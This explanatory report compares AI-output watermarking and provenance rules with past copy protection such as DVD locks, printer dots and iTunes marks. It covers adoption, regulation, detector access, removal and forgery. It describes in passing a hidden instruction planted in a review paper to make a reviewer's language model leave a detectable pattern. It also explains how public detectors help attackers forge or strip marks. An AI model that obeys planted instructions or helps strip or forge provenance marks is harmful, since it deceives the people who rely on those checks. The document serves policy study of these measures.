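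The disc locks failed quickly because one disclosure opened every copy. Denuvo also runs on customers' own computers, but some games using it have stayed protected for more than a year because few people have had the skill to break it and most games need separate work.

Marks that didn't interfere with use generally lasted longer. Licence notices are the main exception. Fewer than 6% of the applications that Jewitt and colleagues checked had kept the notice from the model they used. The important difference seems to be that a printer adds its dots by default, while a notice survives only if someone copies it. Stable Diffusion's watermark had the same weakness as the notices, because a service that ran the model with different code could lose the watermark without anyone deciding to remove it.

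The locks alone make secrecy seem more important than it was. EFF published one of the codes used in printer tracking dots in 2005, and people still used the dots to expose forged Pokémon cards twenty years later.

Licences and laws restrained companies long after the copy protection technology had failed. The DVD CCA was still enforcing its licence against Kaleidescape fifteen years after DeCSS appeared. Region codes only partly fit this pattern, because some manufacturers seem to have breached their licences and the shops that altered players had never signed one.

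Apple's music shop is the closest case to a direct comparison between a lock and a mark, because it used both on the same files. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recount that the songs it sold from 2003 were encrypted and also contained the buyer's name, email address or account ID. By 2009 Apple had removed the encryption from its whole catalogue but kept the buyer's details in the files. Liu and colleagues think customers accepted this because the shop was cheap and convenient and the mark did not affect playback. The case shows that buyers tolerated the mark, but Liu and colleagues give no figures on leaks it helped to trace, so it doesn't show whether the mark deterred anyone.

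The thirteen cases are the well-documented ones, so the table may leave out locks that worked without attracting attention and secret marks that nobody has discovered.

### Where provenance has it easier

Most copy protection antagonized paying customers. Graber and Lai (2015) give the example of an e-book that a buyer may copy to only a few devices or print only in low quality. They call such locks "rather blunt instruments" because they can also prevent uses that the law permits. A watermark doesn't stop anyone from using a picture, so the people most likely to want to remove it are those who intend to deceive someone.

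Some honest users object as well. *AI Watermarking* cites a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output, and reports that the fear of losing users contributed to OpenAI's 2024 decision not to add a watermark. People do not always do what they say in surveys, but some have understandable reasons to object. Liu and colleagues point out that a label such as "AI-generated" can be unfair to someone who wrote a careful prompt and edited the result, or who used the model to correct their English.

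Marks can also be useful when some pictures lack them, because an unmarked picture doesn't affect the marks on others. This differs from a lock on a film, which is defeated once there is a single unlocked copy.

### Where provenance has it harder

Ordinary fine-tuning can erase a watermark embedded in a model's weights without anyone intending it, whereas people who decrypt a DVD do so deliberately. A law against removing watermarks would either fail to cover this kind of loss or punish people for normal work on a model.

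The person running the model usually gains nothing by preserving the mark. Studios marked screeners to catch leaks, and printer manufacturers added dots because they feared regulation. Liu and colleagues looked for uses of text watermarks that would give someone a similar motive. A developer could use its own watermark to keep its models' output out of later training data. An organisation could privately run an open-weight model to reword a confidential report and add a watermark linked to the original, so that it could trace a leaked version.

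In the third suggestion, the person who wants to check the text adds the mark. For example, a conference organiser hides an instruction in a paper sent out for review, and if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model, the resulting report contains a detectable pattern. This needs no watermark in the weights, so in principle it could work with any open-weight model that follows the instruction. But it covers only text produced from a document prepared this way, and most synthetic content isn't.

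No one can withdraw the unmarked models already in circulation, either. Liang argues for watermarking in *A Case for Watermarking Generative Models* but concedes that covering every language model would require recalling the ones already released. With DVDs, the studios had to keep using broken copy protection because existing discs and players depended on it, whereas old models give users a permanent way to avoid a new watermark.

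A missing mark does not show that a person made something, and companies that offer detectors warn users about this. OpenAI's public checking tool draws no firm conclusion when it finds no mark, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several innocent reasons for a missing mark, including a short passage, a translation or a file that lost its metadata when someone saved it again.

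### Adoption and detection

The share of AI content that a detector catches depends on two quantities:

share caught = share from models that mark × detection rate

If 40% of AI content comes from models that mark their output, detectors that find 70% of marked content catch 0.40 × 0.70 = 28% of all AI content. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for AI content as a whole. Perfect detection would raise the share caught to only 40%, while doubling the marked share to 80%, with detection still at 70%, would raise it to 56%.

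Suppose that half of a collection of 1,000 items is AI-made and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate. At 28% coverage, it flags 140 of the AI items and 5 of the others, so a positive result is right about 97% of the time. But 360 of the 855 unflagged items are AI-made, so an unflagged item still has a 42% chance of being AI-made, compared with 50% before the test.

Adoption and detection also vary with the source. The figures below are again illustrative.

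| Source | Share of all AI content | Share marked | Detection rate | Caught, as a share of all AI content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed models | 50% | 95% | 95% | 45.1% |
| Companies using open-weight models | 35% | 60% | 70% | 14.7% |
| Private copies of open-weight models | 15% | 10% | 40% | 0.6% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 86% | 60.4% |

In this example, if more durable marks doubled the detection rate for private copies, the total would rise by 0.6 percentage points. Persuading companies to mark 90% of their open-weight output instead of 60% would add more than seven points. More durable marks become valuable only when people use the marked versions of a model.

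The total also doesn't show how much deceptive content the detectors catch, which is what matters most to a fact-checker. People who want to deceive have a reason to choose the source whose output is least often marked. If 70% of deceptive content came from private copies, 20% from companies and 10% from hosted closed models, the same detectors would catch only about 20% of it.

### The case for compulsory marking

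Because coverage depends heavily on adoption, the best argument for compulsory marking is that few companies would do it alone. Liu and colleagues explain that a company that watermarks its text may lose customers to one that does not, even if everyone would be better off with marks. *AI Watermarking* makes a similar argument and adds that government action could bring common standards and independent tests of whether the marks work. A rule that binds all competitors removes much of the disadvantage of going first.

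The European duty has already changed what large companies do. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the company introduced the watermark to comply with the AI Act, and that it applies worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it by region. Anthropic has since extended it to many older models and to Claude's output on other companies' cloud services. OpenAI also began marking text in the EU, two years after deciding against it. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that regulation alone would not bring about widespread adoption, but for hosted services it seems to have done more than they expected.

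Supporters can accept that marks are breakable. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, considers watermarks more accurate and harder to erase or forge than other ways of identifying AI content, but accepts that a motivated person can weaken them. In the final European Code, Bontcheva and colleagues justify combining metadata with a watermark on the grounds that a single technique is usually not enough. If most people never try to remove a mark, even an imperfect one will identify much ordinary synthetic content, leaving investigators more time for the rest.

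This argument is weaker for open weights. A rule can require a company to mark its app's output, whichever model the app uses, but a rule about the weights also affects everyone who adapts them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* notes that no known technique is guaranteed to survive adaptation by other developers, and warns that requiring watermarks for all generative models could restrict that adaptation. A developer required to guarantee a lasting mark might have to forbid fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people choose open weights.

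Bans on removal carry a similar risk. *AI Watermarking* examined 43 American and European bills and laws from 2022 to early 2025. Seven would have prohibited removing disclosures, and only one of those, from Ohio, required an intent to hide that AI had made the content. Read literally, the other six could have covered someone who compressed a picture or a researcher who tested a watermark.

### Public detectors and secure watermarks

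A detector that lets readers check for a mark also lets anyone trying to remove or forge it see whether they have succeeded. Felten therefore ranked marks without a public detector as the safest. *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for three-dimensional scenes, draws on the SDMI challenge to argue that systems meant to resist attack should avoid relying on a public detector.

Companies allow different levels of access to their detectors depending on the kind of content. Anyone can use OpenAI's tool to check images and audio, or ask Google's Gemini whether an image or video carries Google's watermark, according to EBU Spotlight, a site run by the European Broadcasting Union. Anthropic has a public checker for signed metadata but limits its text detector to approved users, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and certain business customers. The European Code permits such limits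 for free-form text and requires signatories to protect access to any detector if unrestricted use could compromise the mark.

Restricting access means someone has to decide who counts as a journalist or a researcher, and Liu and colleagues expect disputes about fairness and competition. Everyone else has to trust the company's answers. *AI Watermarking* asks whether anyone would notice if the operator of a detection service gave false ones.

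Keeping a detector private also doesn't prevent people from offering removal tools. The copyright research centre CREATe (2026) reported that soon after Anthropic announced its text watermark, a developer released a program that he said could remove it. Without a public detector, most people cannot tell whether his claim is true.

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues measured how much a public detector for text watermarks helps an attacker. They varied how much information it revealed, from a score for each token to a simple yes or no. The detector made the watermark easier to remove only for people who wanted to change very little of the text. Those willing to rewrite more could already weaken the watermark without a detector, and with less loss of quality. Forgery was the greater danger, because the detector helped people make unmarked text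 pass as marked.

Their remedy is a watermark with two keys, one used by the public detector and the other kept by the provider. In genuine output the two signals should be about equally strong. Someone who uses the public detector to remove or forge the mark can adjust only the public signal, which leaves an imbalance that the provider can test for. Milis and colleagues found that this private check could identify the forgeries.

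The method suits a company that controls its model and can run the private check. An open-weight developer would have to train both signals into the weights. Fine-tuning might then weaken them unequally and make unaltered text look tampered with. Preventing forgery would also achieve less, because anyone can make a downloaded model produce harmful text with a genuine mark.

### What a mark proves about a person

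The mark on a screener cassette could identify its recipient because each cassette had a different mark, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file. If three million people download a model, its watermark can show that a text probably came from that model, but any of them, or anyone they gave a copy to, could have generated it.

A developer could in theory give every downloader a slightly different version, and a 22-bit mark would be enough to distinguish more than four million people. But if one of them shared the file, everyone who used that copy would produce text with the first person's mark. The screener cases had a milder version of this problem, since several people could handle a marked disc before it leaked. Thousands of people can share a copy of a model, and each may use it for years. Individual marks would also raise the privacy objection that EFF made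 to printer dots, and would give honest users a reason to look for an unmarked copy.

Even a hosted service's watermark may reveal little about who wrote a text. Claude's watermark does not identify the user, and Anthropic states that it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If Claude translates a person's essay, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose all the words. A university that found the watermark in a student's essay would still need to ask what the student had used Claude for.

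Marks are also weak evidence of which company made an output. Most can be forged. *AI Watermarking* warns that someone can also construct a key that appears to match an existing image, so a company cannot prove that it made a picture just by producing a key that fits. Liu and colleagues suggest that a neutral body such as Hugging Face could keep verified records of developers' watermarks. If developers had to register a key before releasing a model, they could not invent one later to fit a dispute.

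### Lessons from computer security

*Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models* (Gleichauf and Geer, 2024) compares watermarks with other security measures rather than with DRM, and argues that lawmakers should first decide whom a watermark is meant to stop. The older cases support this advice. Printer dots caught a forger who probably never thought about them, but they would be poor protection against an intelligence service. A text watermark might likewise be good enough for a school but useless against a foreign government.

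Gleichauf and Geer also apply the security principle of "no silent failure", that people should be able to tell when a protection has stopped working. The studios knew within weeks that DeCSS existed. If a company's fine-tuning erases a model's watermark, nobody is notified, and the detector just finds no mark. Downstream providers can discover the loss by testing their own output, but nobody will do so for private copies.

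They also recommend having a replacement ready before an algorithm fails. They suggest running two algorithms side by side, so that if one is compromised, an operator can quickly switch it off. A hosted service could do this. An open-weight developer could train two watermarks into a model, but could not switch off either one in copies people had already downloaded.

Two of Gleichauf and Geer's arguments go too far. They say a watermark depends on a secret algorithm, so disclosing the algorithm would discredit every mark already issued. Many current watermarks use a published method and a secret key. Anthropic, for example, has named the method it uses. A leaked key would still be serious, but a developer can limit the damage by using different keys for different models. They also write that open-source models "exist in no jurisdiction". This is true of copies on private computers, but the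 developers, hosting sites and companies that build products on the models all have legal addresses.

### Muffett's comparison with DRM

*Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn't work*, by the software engineer Muffett, makes the most direct comparison between provenance rules and copy protection. Muffett was responding to a draft of California's AB 853 that would have banned large platforms, including messaging apps, from stripping provenance data. Apps such as Signal compress pictures to send them quickly, and he feared that the bill would force them to manage secret signing keys. An open-source app could not easily hide those keys from its users, just as free DVD software could not keep the secrets that the CSS licence required.

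The objection is strongest where a law requires software to act against its user. A duty to preserve metadata is milder than a lock because it does not stop anyone from viewing or sharing a picture. The law California passed also prohibits only knowing removal, although a platform that deliberately compresses every picture may know that it is removing metadata.

Muffett's separate essay on keeping model weights secret, *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, compares AI with Unix, an operating system owned by the American telephone company AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, and people copied it despite strict legal terms. Controlling the code became pointless around 1995, when the free system Linux became a credible replacement. The essay is about theft rather than marking, but it adds a point missing from the DVD cases, which is that people did not have to break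 the protection once they had a good alternative without it. Users of open-weight models already have such alternatives.

Muffett would prefer to mark authentic content, because he expects fakes to far outnumber it. A newspaper could sign its photographs, and readers could check the signatures whatever software forgers used. This doesn't require open-weight models to mark their outputs, and the work falls to people who benefit from it. It also fits the history of copy protection, in which studios and e-book shops marked their own copies.

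But signing authentic pictures leaves most of the uncertainty in place. Signing systems can fail, as Nikon's did, and most genuine photographs, including those that witnesses take on ordinary phones, may remain unsigned for years. A reader who sees an unsigned picture of a bombing would not know whether AI made it or the photographer had an older phone.
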